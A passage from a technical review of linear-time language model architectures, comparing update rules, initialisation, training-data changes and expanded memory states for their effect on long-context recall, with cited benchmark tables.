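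Bick and colleagues' account of the mechanism may still be right. Their data show several blurred heads doing the work of one sharp head, and they note that Mamba models catch up on MMLU with much longer training. MMLU is also an easy lookup, since the prompt lists only four options, on neighbouring lines just before the answer. Linear models have little trouble at that distance, and they answered the birth-year test almost perfectly when it had no filler. Llamba-8B comes within 8 points of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU but scores 20.0% against 90.8% on SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages. The two models differ in more than architecture, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how weak recall can be in a model that scores well on MMLU.

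Bick and colleagues trace the weakness to the fixed size of the state. The results fit this explanation less well, because a short multiple-choice question takes up a tiny fraction of an 8B model's state. MMLU scores alone cannot show whether Allen-Zhu's linear models developed sharper aggregate heads or more of them.

### What the starting point can teach

Allen-Zhu argues that the remaining problem is learning, because an architecture may be able to express a computation that training never finds. A Transformer stores every token without having to learn to, whereas a linear model must learn to keep the names and years in its state while it processes unrelated text.

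One way to test this is to change a network's initial parameter values. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) uses *mimetic initialisation*, which makes state space layers such as Mamba's start out behaving like plain linear attention. The model therefore begins with a memory that keeps everything and can learn later what to forget. The initial values also copy a structure found in the layers responsible for copying and recall in pretrained models. The paper reports large improvements on both tasks. Since the architecture and state size stay the same, the usual initialisation must have been limiting the models' performance.

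*Autocorrelation Matters* (2024) found a similar effect in S4D, an older state space model. Initializing a suitable share of its state channels with no decay improved results on a set of long-range tasks, including text and image processing. These tasks have little to do with recall in a language model, so the result supports only the general point that models may fail to learn slow forgetting on their own.

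### A layer that learns to forget

Lindqvist and Orvieto show this failure more directly. They trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, giving every design a state of 131,072 numbers. Plain linear attention copied 91.4% of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 90.4%. GDN, which multiplies each head's whole state by a single decay factor, copied 88.0%. GLA and KDA, which have a separate decay factor for each channel, copied only 66.8% and 48.5%.

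Channel-wise decay is more flexible, and GLA and KDA could have kept everything by setting every decay factor to one, but training did not find that solution. In GLA, 30.7% of the channels lost half their content in less than one token, as did 43.7% in KDA, so these channels were useless for copying. When the researchers set all the decay factors to one without retraining, GDN's accuracy did not change, because its heads had already learned to keep almost everything. KDA's accuracy fell to 0.4%, because the rest of its layer had adapted to the fast forgetting.

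These layers were trained only on recall, so the experiment shows that training can waste memory even when no other task competes for it. On the MQAR lookup test, the same study found that recall grew roughly in proportion to state size, while adding parameters at a fixed state size made little difference. Extrapolating from small models gave a prediction of about 3,600 recalled pairs for a full-size layer. Full-size layers trained on 4,096 pairs recalled 3,442 with DeltaNet and 3,018 with plain linear attention.

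### Rewarding recall during pretraining

Ordinary text contains so few recall tokens that training on it rewards this ability only weakly. Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two ways of increasing the reward without changing the architecture, the number of training tokens or the number of optimiser steps.

The first method, sentence repetition, copies passages averaging 64 tokens to later in the same training text. When copies make up about 10% of the tokens, the share of recall tokens rises from 1.7% to 2.86%. The second method changes the loss. It runs the model again on the same text, cut into windows of at most 512 tokens, and compares each token's probability with and without the longer context. If the longer context makes a token more than about 2.7 times as likely, the loss weights that token more heavily, by up to five times. A token gets extra weight only if the model already makes some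 use of the distant text, so this method can only strengthen recall that already exists.

The researchers applied both methods during the last 20% of pretraining to five models of about 340 million parameters, and trained one more KDA model using both from the start. The table shows average accuracy on two tests of extracting facts from documents.

| Model | Ordinary training | Both methods, last 20% | Both methods throughout |
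|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 52.1% | 65.4% | not tested |
| KDA | 21.0% | 39.1% | 48.9% |
| GDN | 14.9% | 34.6% | not tested |
| DeltaNet | 14.7% | 34.0% | not tested |
| GLA | 12.2% | 29.2% | not tested |

The KDA model that trained with both methods throughout came within about 3 points of ordinary softmax attention without a larger state. For recall tokens whose first mention was at least 512 tokens back, all four linear designs reached a lower loss than ordinary softmax attention. But general prediction got somewhat worse. KDA's average perplexity on LAMBADA and WikiText rose from 27.8 to 29.7 with the late treatment, and by about as much with the full one.

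Softmax attention also improved, so a gap remained between the architectures. On distant recall tokens, the linear models' disadvantage in loss against a softmax model with the same treatment shrank by about 30% to 40%. Each setting had only one training run. The results show that ordinary training leaves much of linear models' recall ability undeveloped, but not that training can close the whole gap.

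Better recall of single tokens did not always produce correct answers either. On RULER's needle tests and one that the researchers added, the fully treated KDA model predicted 98.1% of answer tokens correctly when given the preceding ones, up from 91.9% with ordinary training. When it had to generate complete answers from the standard prompt, its accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 54.4%. Some failures were also unexplained. On one version of the test, the model scored 99% at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. With a small change to the prompt's wording, the late treatment cut GDN's score at 4,000 tokens from 72% to 4%.

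### More text or different text

More training on ordinary text improves recall in linear models, but slowly. In the repetition study, a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba went from 25.1% to 34.7% on the original prompts when its training text grew from 10 billion to 50 billion tokens. A Transformer of the same size scored 42.5% after 10 billion. A slightly larger Mamba reached only 39.3% after 300 billion tokens from the same collection. Mamba-2 did better, at 46.7%, but needed 300 billion tokens to come close to what the Transformer achieved with 50 billion. More text may not be enough for exact recall, since NVIDIA's Mamba-2 still failed the phone-book test after its longest training run.

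Changing the training text worked better in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, especially when they did it from the start of training. They trained KDA models of 62 million parameters with about 10% repeated text, either for the last tenth of training or from the first step. They then tested recall with prompts that repeated the exact words before the answer. Late repetition raised accuracy by 8.0 points and early repetition by 21.4, and both increased general prediction loss by the same amount. In the 340-million-parameter KDA model, recall was worse with a target of 58% copied text than with 22%, and general prediction suffered more.

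Allen-Zhu also recommends mixing retrieval and multi-step questions into the pretraining text from the beginning. In earlier experiments in the same series, a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions could not learn error correction from a short round of further training, and needed about as much extra training as the original pretraining. None of the 64 large runs tested the recommendation, and Lindqvist and Orvieto's evidence covers models only up to 340 million parameters, so how much a richer mix of text would improve recall in an 8B linear model is unknown.

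## Can a better rule for updating the memory close the gap?

Rewarding recall during training is a recent idea. For most of the past six years, researchers who wanted better linear-time models kept the usual training text and changed the update rule, the formula by which a layer writes each token into its state. The rules have become more elaborate, and some of the largest open models now use them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro that November, and 69 of their 93 layers use KDA, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Newer rules score better than older ones, but it is harder to establish how much of the gain comes from a better memory.

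### Letting old content fade

Plain linear attention adds every key-value pair to the state and never removes one:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Each new pair therefore interferes with later lookups.

RetNet multiplies the state by a constant γ, slightly below one, before each write:

S_t = γ S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

An entry from n tokens ago now has weight γⁿ, so the sum stops growing and recent tokens dominate it. But the weight depends only on the entry's age. With γ = 0.99, an entry falls to 0.7% of its original weight after 500 tokens, whether it holds the main character's name or the weather in the opening scene.

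Mamba-2 replaces the constant with a factor α_t that the layer computes from the current token:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

The layer can hold its memory through a stretch of filler by keeping α_t close to one, and clear it when a new document begins. GLA also lets each key channel fade at its own rate. If D_t is a matrix with one decay factor per channel on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the rule becomes

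S_t = S_{t−1} D_t + v_t k_tᵀ

Some channels can then carry content for thousands of tokens while others cover only the current phrase.

### Writing only the correction

Fading is a poor remedy when two entries compete for the same key. Suppose one message puts a meeting on Tuesday and a later one moves it to Thursday. If both writes use the same key, a fading state returns Thursday mixed with a weakened Tuesday. DeltaNet uses the delta rule to replace the old value. It reads what the state already returns for the new key and writes only the difference:

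S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

The key has length one, and the layer computes the write strength β_t, between 0 and 1, from the current token. After the update, reading the state with that key returns (1 − β_t) times the old reading plus β_t times the new value. When β_t = 1, the new value replaces the old reading.

The rule also helps when keys merely overlap. Suppose a head stores 3 under the key (1, 0) and then 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The values are single numbers, so the state is a row of two numbers. Plain addition gives

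3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 4)

The first key now returns 6 instead of 3, and the second returns 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 instead of 5. A decay factor of 0.9 before the second write would barely help, giving 5.7 and 6.62. Under the delta rule, the state after the first write is (3, 0), which already returns 1.8 for the second key. The rule therefore writes only the missing 3.2:

(3, 0) + 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.92, 2.56)

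The second key returns exactly 5. The first returns 4.92, which is still wrong but closer to 3 than before.

The older entry's error is smaller here because a write shifts its reading by the write's size times the overlap between the keys, and the delta rule wrote 3.2 where addition wrote 5. The delta rule usually has this advantage, but not always. If the first value had been −3, the state would have returned −1.8 for the second key, the correction would have been 6.8, and the older entry would have had a larger error than under addition.

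The state (3, 4) gives exact answers to both queries, but one pass of the delta rule does not reach it because each write corrects only the reading for its own key. If the text repeated both pairs, the error on the first would drop from 1.92 to 0.69, and each further repetition would shrink it by the same factor.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced KDA, describes both rules as learning steps. The delta rule takes one step of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, on the squared error between the value read from the state and the new value, with β_t as the learning rate. Plain addition takes a step towards making the value read from the state as large as possible in the direction of the new value. That goal has no upper limit, so the state keeps growing.

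The correction makes training harder to parallelise, because what a token writes now depends on every earlier write. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, describe how chunk-by-chunk training can still work. At full write strength and without decay, the correction u_t that token t writes is

u_t = v_t − S_0 k_t − Σ_s (k_s · k_t) u_s

where S_0 is the state at the start of the chunk and the sum runs over earlier tokens in the same chunk. Software can compute all the dot products at once and then solve these equations in order.

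### Correcting and fading together

DeltaNet can fix one association at a time, but Cerruti and colleagues point out that it cannot clear stale content in bulk. GDN adds Mamba-2's decay factor to the delta rule:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

A head can now drop everything when the topic changes and still overwrite a single value precisely. But it has only one decay factor, so forgetting one thing weakens everything else it stores by the same proportion.

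KDA replaces that factor with one per channel, as in GLA:

S_t = S_{t−1} D_t + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} D_t k_t) k_tᵀ

RWKV-7 also combines channel-wise decay with a correction, in a looser form:

S_t = S_{t−1} D_t − (S_{t−1} k_t)(b_t ⊙ k_t)ᵀ + v_t k_tᵀ

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, and b_t holds a separate correction strength for each channel. RWKV-7 reads the old value before the decay and always writes the new value in full, so the amount it removes need not match the amount it adds. *FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that letting these amounts differ rules out the fastest chunk algorithm. KDA uses the same key and the same strength for both the removal and the write. *Kimi Linear* reports that this cuts one group of matrix computations from four to two and eliminates three others.

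In Cerruti and colleagues' sweep of 350-million-parameter models, KDA trained with Muon reached the lowest loss, while a pure GDN model trained fastest. Their runs were too small to rank designs reliably, but the results are consistent with finer control improving prediction while somewhat slowing training.

### KDA's synthetic tests

Zhang and colleagues compared KDA with GDN and Mamba-2 on three artificial tasks. In the palindrome task, the model reads random tokens and must output them in reverse order. The second task is MQAR. In the third, the model must keep track of 64 separate stacks as the input describes items being added and removed, where the last item in is the first out. The researchers trained each model directly on each task for up to 20,000 steps and tried several learning rates.

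KDA had the highest accuracy on all three tasks as sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On the palindrome and MQAR tasks, it also learned much faster than GDN. Mamba-2, which has decay but no delta rule, failed on all three.

The models were tiny, with two layers of two heads each. Each head had keys and values of length 128, so the whole state held 65,536 numbers. The state in Allen-Zhu's 8B linear models is 512 times as large. Capacity matters much more in a model that small, so a rule that uses it better can help more. The reported scores are also training accuracies.

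The ranking was reversed in Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying experiment, which used single layers with twice that state size. GDN did much better than KDA there because many of KDA's channels had learned to forget almost immediately. The order of the output may explain part of the conflict. Copying requires the model to retain every token for the full length of the sequence, whereas producing a palindrome starts with the most recent tokens, which channels that forget quickly still hold.

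The same study compared DeltaNet with plain linear attention, with no decay in either, which gives a cleaner estimate of what the delta rule adds. DeltaNet recalled 14% more pairs on MQAR, and the two were about equal on copying. The delta rule therefore seems to improve recall of key-value pairs, but by much less than Mamba-2's failure in the smaller test suggests.

### Is the delta rule a substitute for looking at the last few tokens?

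Allen-Zhu raises a more basic objection, which concerns Canon layers. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector h_t a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

h′_t = h_t + w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_{t−1} + w_2 ⊙ h_{t−2} + w_3 ⊙ h_{t−3}

Each w is a learned vector with one number per channel, and every position uses the same four vectors. The name refers to the musical canon. A model can place such a sum at four points in a layer: before the attention or recurrent part, after that part computes its queries, keys and values, before the feed-forward block, and inside that block.

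The operation passes information between neighbours directly. For instance, a surname's vector can pick up the first name without an attention head retrieving it. Canon layers add less than 0.2% to the parameters, and in an early optimised version they lengthen a Transformer's training step by 2% to 3%. In Part 4.1, even random weights kept fixed during training gave large gains, which suggests that access to nearby tokens matters more than the exact weighting.

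Allen-Zhu kept the short convolution that the linear designs already have after their input projections and added Canon layers at the other three places. The table shows average accuracy on the 13 standard benchmarks. GDN2 and Gated DeltaNet-2 are different designs.

| Model | 1.3B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLA5 | 56.9 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 | 63.7 | 68.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 58.1 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
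| GLA5 with Canon layers | 59.7 | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| GDN2 with Canon layers | 59.4 | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Mamba-2 with Canon layers | 58.1 | 63.6 | 67.2 |

Without Canon layers, GDN2 leads GLA5 at every size, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Adding Canon layers shrinks the gap to at most 0.3 points, and GLA5 is ahead at 1.3B. With Canon layers, the two models' training loss curves also nearly coincide, including the small bumps; both models saw the same batches in the same order. GDN2 gained about half as much from Canon layers as GLA5 did, and Mamba-2 gained clearly only at 3B.

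Allen-Zhu concludes that on standard benchmarks the delta rule and Mamba-2's more complex update mostly help a model use its last few tokens, which Canon layers do more simply. The delta rule could plausibly do this when neighbouring tokens have similar keys. The state then returns roughly the previous token's value when the layer processes the next token, so the correction is close to the difference between their values and each write combines neighbouring tokens.

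The comparison is unusually well controlled, and the pattern holds at three sizes, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the delta rule. GLA5 has a decay factor for each channel, while GDN2 has one per head, so GDN2 gains the delta rule's correction but loses per-channel control over forgetting. These two effects could cancel out. Comparing GLA with KDA would settle this, since both use channel-wise decay but only KDA applies the correction. However, KDA was not among the 64 runs.

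Some differences also remain after Canon layers are added. On LAMBADA, GDN2's perplexity was about 6% lower than GLA5's at 1.3B and 3B, though the two were level at 8B. GDN2 also kept a one-point lead on MMLU at 8B. *Kimi Linear* provides weak evidence that local mixing matters less in some models. Removing the short convolution from a small KDA hybrid raised validation perplexity only from 5.65 to 5.70, but this tested one convolution inside the KDA layers, not Canon layers throughout the model.

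Recall is a fairer test of the delta rule, because the rule is meant to reduce interference. But GDN2 had no consistent advantage over GLA5 in the birth-year test. The combination of both mechanisms did better in Lindqvist and Orvieto's smaller models. After ordinary training, KDA extracted facts from documents better than GLA or GDN, but it closed less than a quarter of the gap between GLA and softmax attention.

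### Separate controls for erasing and writing

Several designs from 2026 start from a restriction that GDN and KDA share. The single number β_t sets both how much old content the layer removes and how much new content it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2, from NVIDIA, replaces it with two lists of gates. With the faded state written as S̄ = S_{t−1} D_t, the rule is

S_t = S̄ + (w_t ⊙ v_t − S̄ (b_t ⊙ k_t)) k_tᵀ

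The erase gates b_t determine which key channels take part in reading the old value, and the write gates w_t determine which channels of the new value to store. If every gate equals β_t, the rule reduces to KDA.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained it at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found it the strongest overall of the recurrent designs they tested, with the clearest gains on needle tests with several keys. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) used the same training recipe for its own version of KDA. The table combines both sets of results, with accuracy averaged over nine common-sense and reading tests.

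| Model | Trained by | Average accuracy | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | Hatamizadeh and colleagues | 51.8 | 16.79 |
| GDN | Hatamizadeh and colleagues | 52.1 | 16.40 |
| KDA | Hatamizadeh and colleagues | 52.3 | 16.81 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | Hatamizadeh and colleagues | 53.1 | 15.90 |
| KDA with a bounded gate | Siems and colleagues | 54.1 | 15.73 |
| Complex KDA | Siems and colleagues | 54.1 | 15.78 |

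The second KDA uses a gate that limits how much any channel can fade in one step. It scored 1.8 points higher than the first KDA and a point higher than Gated DeltaNet-2. Siems and colleagues say the gate may have contributed to the difference, but other details of the two groups' training could have too. The two implementations of KDA differed by more than the published versions of KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 did. The gain of 0.8 points from separate gates is also within the range that Allen-Zhu found between random seeds at this scale.

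Complex KDA shows that a more expressive update rule does not necessarily improve a language model. Ordinary KDA can shrink or overwrite parts of its state but cannot rotate it. Siems and colleagues let the decay factors go down to −1 and the correction strength up to 2, so that a single update can also rotate the state. A one-layer model could then track the order of three hidden objects through a series of rearrangements, as in a shell game, far beyond its training length of 32 steps. It failed with only one of the two ranges extended. The trained 1.3B language model used the new ranges, mainly in its first layers, but its benchmark average did not change.

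Sun and colleagues at Meituan tested the separate ingredients more systematically, using a gating scheme close to that of Gated DeltaNet-2. They trained six 1.3-billion-parameter hybrids on 100 billion tokens, with full attention in every fourth layer, and varied only the update rule in the linear layers. Accuracy is measured on seven tests, and LongBench is a set of long-document tasks.

| Decay per channel | Write strength per channel | Separate erasing and writing | Average accuracy | LongBench |
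|---|---|---|---|---|
| no (GDN) | no | no | 52.8 | 15.1 |
| no | yes | no | 53.3 | 16.8 |
| yes (KDA) | no | no | 53.2 | 16.4 |
| yes | yes | no | 54.0 | 16.0 |
| yes | no | yes | 53.9 | 16.7 |
| yes | yes | yes | 53.4 | 18.3 |

Every refinement beat GDN on both measures, but their ranking depends on the measure. The most elaborate rule did best on long documents but was only average on accuracy. It averaged 61.4% on RULER at 8,000 tokens, against 55.0% for KDA. Scores on individual tests varied widely. On tracking variable values in 4,000 tokens of text, KDA scored 4.1%, the version with channel-wise writing 47.1% and the most elaborate rule 21.2%. Each model was trained only once, so the broad improvement over GDN is more credible than any ranking of the refinements.

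### Choosing where to erase

Gated DeltaNet-2 still reads old content through the current key, so it cannot remove an entry stored under an unrelated key. Suppose the state holds 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), and the model then reads text that makes this entry obsolete and writes 2 under the key (0.8, −0.6). The keys are perpendicular, so after a delta write under the second, reading with the first still returns exactly 5. Channel-wise decay could weaken the old entry, but it would also weaken everything else in those channels.

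Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, add an erasing step with its own learned direction e_t and strength γ_t:

S̃ = S̄ − γ_t (S̄ e_t) e_tᵀ

S_t = S̃ + β_t (v_t − S̃ k_t) k_tᵀ

In the example, erasing at full strength along (0.6, 0.8) removes the 5, and the ordinary delta rule then writes the 2. The erase comes first because erasing after the write could damage the new entry.

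Li and colleagues trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model and a 25-billion-parameter model with 2.8 billion parameters active for each token. At both sizes, their rule did better than a KDA-like baseline and several other update rules. After a further 80 billion tokens of long-context training, the larger model also did best in tests from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. These runs are larger than those behind the other 2026 variants, so the gain is less likely to be noise.

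Why it works is less certain. Li and colleagues report that the erase and write directions became nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.1. But two random directions in a head with 128 channels would average about 0.07, so this alone is weak evidence that the model learned to separate the two operations. They also found that the model erases most strongly when ordinary decay is weak, which is better evidence, since that is when stale content would otherwise build up.

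*The Query Knows What to Forget* (Gupta, Das and Gupta, 2026) chooses the extra direction differently. When a layer reads its state, anything stored there that overlaps with the query causes interference, but the delta rule corrects only what overlaps with the key. The paper's method takes the part of the query perpendicular to the key, reads the old state in that direction, and subtracts up to a quarter of the result from what the layer writes. If the query also overlaps with the key, the subtraction cancels some of the interference in the same token's output.

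They added this to Gated DeltaNet-2 in models of 340 million parameters, trained on passages of 2,048 tokens with two random seeds. Prediction loss did not change. On a single-needle test at 8,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 91.6% with one seed and from 50.6% to 84.2% with the other. As a control, they replaced the query with a fixed random direction. Accuracy was then 66.0% with the first seed, almost no gain, but 82.0% with the second, nearly the full gain. The single-needle test also doesn't measure the recall weakness that matters most, which is extracting facts from documents. Accuracy on that task rose from about 4% to 8%, a gain that was consistent across seeds but left accuracy very low.

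### Spending less on the gates

In *Muir*, which describes a design developed at Google, Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer (2026) argue that Gated DeltaNet-2 allocates its parameters poorly. Its erase and write gates each need a full matrix, and the two matrices make up a sixth of a layer's parameters. To match a Transformer's size, a model with vectors of 2,048 numbers has to narrow its feed-forward block from 8,192 to 5,888.

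They found that the state is much less sensitive to the erase gate than to the write gate. The layer's activation function and the scaling of keys to length one concentrate most of each key in a few channels, leaving little for an erase gate to act on in the others. Muir therefore builds its gates from thin matrices, with the thinnest for erasing, and uses the saved parameters to widen the feed-forward block by about 30%.

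Muir also changes how the layer reads its state. Channels that fade slowly accumulate much larger numbers than channels that fade quickly, so they dominate every reading, and the layer compensates by erasing more than it should. Muir adds a gate on the query that evens out the channels, so the layer can erase less and keep associations for longer.

At four sizes between 166 million and 1.34 billion parameters, Muir's perplexity was about 2% lower than Gated DeltaNet-2's and 2.5% to 3.6% lower than a Transformer's. Most of the improvement over Gated DeltaNet-2 came from Muir's thinner gates and wider feed-forward block. Similarly, Allen-Zhu found that shrinking the output gate and reusing its parameters helped GLA5 and GDN2. Muir's gain on extracting facts from documents came mainly from its new way of reading its memory.

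Gangavarapu and colleagues also report that the largest Muir beat the Transformer on synthetic tests with several needles and with chains of facts, where linear models usually fall far behind. One version of Muir, trained on passages of 4,096 tokens, found a single passkey almost every time in texts of up to a million tokens, while Gated DeltaNet-2's accuracy collapsed beyond 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. These results are the best evidence so far that a better update rule can repair recall, but they come from one group's small-scale synthetic tests.

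Changing the rule has helped less on real documents. In the runs by Siems and colleagues, KDA scored 30.4% on FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, and Complex KDA scored 31.5%. Replacing every fourth KDA layer with full attention raised the score to 64.8%.

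## Can a larger or growing memory close it?

A better update rule changes what each token writes to the state, but not the state's size. Other researchers have given linear-time models more memory instead. A larger state may make recall easier to learn, even though a short prompt already fills only a tiny part of an 8B model's state. The model can put separate facts in separate places, so it does not have to find directions that keep them apart in one crowded matrix.

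The main obstacle is computation. In ordinary linear attention every token reads and writes the whole state, so a state 1,000 times larger takes 1,000 times as much work. Most of the new designs avoid this by letting each token use only a small part of a large state.

### Updating one part of the state

*Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025), from ByteDance, divides the state into partitions, each the size of an ordinary linear-attention state. For each token, a small gate scores the partitions and selects the best one or two. A selected partition i with gate score e_i follows the rule

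S_t^i = S_{t−1}^i D_t + e_i v_t k_tᵀ

and the others do not change. The token then reads only from the partitions it has just updated. All partitions share the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, so the extra memory adds almost no parameters. The layer also applies a softmax to each key, which concentrates the write on a few channels.

Partitioning the state reduces interference because unrelated tokens tend to go to different partitions. It also slows forgetting, since an entry fades only when its own partition is written to. If 500 tokens were spread evenly over four partitions with a decay factor of 0.99, an entry would fade 125 times and keep 28% of its weight, compared with 0.7% in an unpartitioned state.

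The ByteDance researchers trained 600-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens and 2-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on FDA, SWDE and SQuAD, which all test the extraction of facts from real documents. The expanded model has four partitions and selects one per token.

| Model | Recall, 600M | Recall, 2B | WikiText perplexity, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
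| GLA | 18.6 | 49.3 | 21.30 |
| GDN | 24.8 | 53.8 | 17.08 |
| Sparse state expansion | 31.2 | 61.5 | 16.92 |
| Transformer | 56.0 | 73.0 | 16.46 |

At 2 billion parameters, the expanded state closes about half the gap between GLA and the Transformer. But GLA is a weak baseline here. The researchers removed short convolutions from every model, and GLA's perplexity was 29% higher than the Transformer's. In contrast, Allen-Zhu's GLA5, which has a short convolution, slightly beat Llama. Compared with GDN, the expanded state closes 40% of the gap at 2 billion parameters and 20% at 600 million. Some of that gain may come from the softmax on the keys, which the baselines lack. Adding three full-attention layers to the 2B GLA model helped more than expanding its state and raised recall to 67.5.

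These tests measure recall amid ordinary text, so the result is more informative than most in this area. The same models were also evaluated on RULER's single-needle tests, which are the easier proxy. With a random identifier hidden in 8,000 tokens of essays, the expanded model scored 62.2%, GDN 9.0% and the Transformer 100%.

Adding partitions barely changes the running time on long texts, because the software sorts tokens by partition and processes the groups in parallel. Sorting is inefficient for sequences under about 1,000 tokens, so the software instead copies the whole sequence for each partition and masks the tokens that don't belong to it. The memory still grows with the number of partitions, and training needs an extra loss term to keep the gate from overusing a few of them.

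### A state as large as the model

*Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, takes the idea much further. It starts from GDN, whose heads in this study have 64 rows, all of which every token reads and writes. It replaces those rows with a table of up to 230,400 slots per head, but each token reads only 64 slots and writes 64, so the arithmetic per token stays almost the same.

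To find the right slots, the layer splits a key of 960 numbers into two halves of 480. The score of slot (i, j) in a 480 × 480 grid is the sum of the i-th number in one half and the j-th number in the other. The 64 highest-scoring slots can only come from the 64 highest entries of each half, so the layer doesn't have to compute all 230,400 scores. It then applies GDN's decay and delta rule only to the selected slots.

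Cabannes and colleagues trained 8B models on 1.1 trillion tokens, then on another 16 billion tokens in passages of 128,000. In every model, three quarters of the layers use attention limited to the last 128 tokens. The models differ only in the remaining layers. The table gives RULER accuracy, averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 131,000 tokens.

| Test | GDN | Sparse Delta Memory | Full attention |
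|---|---|---|---|
| One needle (three versions) | 100, 45, 33 | 100, 72, 75 | 99, 89, 70 |
| Needles with different keys, one requested (three versions) | 33, 1, 0 | 59, 5, 1 | 75, 58, 30 |
| Questions about documents (two sets) | 24, 28 | 27, 30 | 39, 38 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 34.3 | 50.3 | 61.3 |

The larger memory closed more than half of the gap on average, but most of the gain came from tests with artificial needles. On the document questions, the closest of these tests to recall amid ordinary text, it scored only 2 to 4 points higher than GDN and 8 to 12 points lower than full attention.

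The state also holds 8 billion numbers, about as many as the model has parameters, and takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per number. By the dimensions given in the paper, the full-attention model's cache would reach that size only after about 230,000 tokens, so the fixed-size model had more memory than full attention at every length in the table. It reads less of that memory, though, because each token uses a tiny part of the state while full attention reads its whole cache. It starts to generate faster than full attention at about 32,000 tokens and is 1.3 times as fast at 131,000. A training step takes 16% longer than GDN's and 26% longer than full attention's.

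By default, training also sets the starting contents of the table, so the state stores general knowledge before the model has read anything. The 8B model reached a lower text loss than full attention (2.253 against 2.285), but the matched parameter counts exclude these starting values. In a 1.4B model, starting from an empty table lowered average benchmark accuracy from 38.5% to 37.3%, slightly below GDN. The RULER average fell from 31.4 to 28.0, still well above GDN's 20.1. So the gain on standard benchmarks came from stored knowledge, while most of the recall gain came from the new memory.

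Size alone explains only part of that recall gain. In models of about 850 million parameters, the RULER average rose from 16.0 with GDN's state of 0.3 million numbers to 20.2 with a table of 42 million. Making the table another 16 times larger added only 1.3 points. In separate 8B runs, a table of 2.3 billion numbers that had more heads and split its keys into four parts averaged 56.7, higher than the 8-billion-number version.

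In a test with 200 key-value pairs, Sparse Delta Memory recalled 30% of the values when the keys were single letters, but only 3% when they were long random identifiers. Full attention scored at least 90% with every type of key. Cabannes and colleagues attribute the difference between key types to collisions, in which similar keys lead to the same slots. Collisions are also useful, because they let a new value replace an old one. When the text changed an entity's value several times, the model returned the latest value in 47 of 48 trials.

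The researchers attribute the rest of the gap to squeezing the text into a fixed-size state. That explanation fits poorly with a table that has more room than the cache, and with a separate training run in which the same design learned to reproduce 16,000 tokens. Their follow-up experiment also suggests that training matters more at short lengths. They trained the 8B models for 400 more steps, about 13 million tokens, mostly on prompts made entirely of needles with different keys. No prompt exceeded 8,000 tokens.

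| Model | 4,000 tokens, before | 4,000 tokens, after | 32,000 tokens, before | 32,000 tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 4.6% | 92.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Sparse Delta Memory | 18.4% | 98.8% | 0.6% | 29.6% |
| Full attention | 97.6% | 100.0% | 45.0% | 87.4% |

GDN's small state was therefore already large enough for the 4,000-token version, but the model had not learned to use it that way. A larger state helped mainly beyond the training length. The extra training used the same sentence templates as the test, so the results show what each design can learn but not how well it would recall an unremarkable fact from ordinary text.

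### A set of states that grows with the text

A KV cache keeps one entry per token, while linear attention keeps one state for the whole text. *Log-Linear Attention* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) develops a method that falls between the two. The method divides the earlier tokens into buckets whose sizes are powers of two and keeps a separate state for each. After 13 tokens, for example, there is one state for the oldest eight tokens, one for the next four and one for the last, because 13 = 8 + 4 + 1. As the text grows, small buckets merge into larger ones. A text of a million tokens needs at most about 21 states.

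To produce an output, the layer reads every state with the same query and adds the results, using weights that it computes from the current token:

y_t = Σ_i λ_i S_t^i q_t

If all the weights were equal, the sum would be the same as ordinary linear attention. The weights let the model favour recent or distant text, but not choose a bucket by its content. The merging also makes the resolution uneven. After exactly 16 or 4,096 tokens, for example, a single state holds all the earlier text. In *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention*, Amin, Li and colleagues (2026) compute the weights with a small two-layer network, so that each level can scale independently.

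Training on a text of length T takes computation proportional to T log T. With optimised code, a log-linear version of Mamba-2 trained faster than a Transformer at lengths of about 32,000 tokens and above. Guo and colleagues also made a log-linear version of GDN and trained models of roughly 700 to 800 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. The log-linear GDN had a WikiText perplexity of 21.45, compared with 21.73 for ordinary GDN and 21.13 for a Transformer of similar size.

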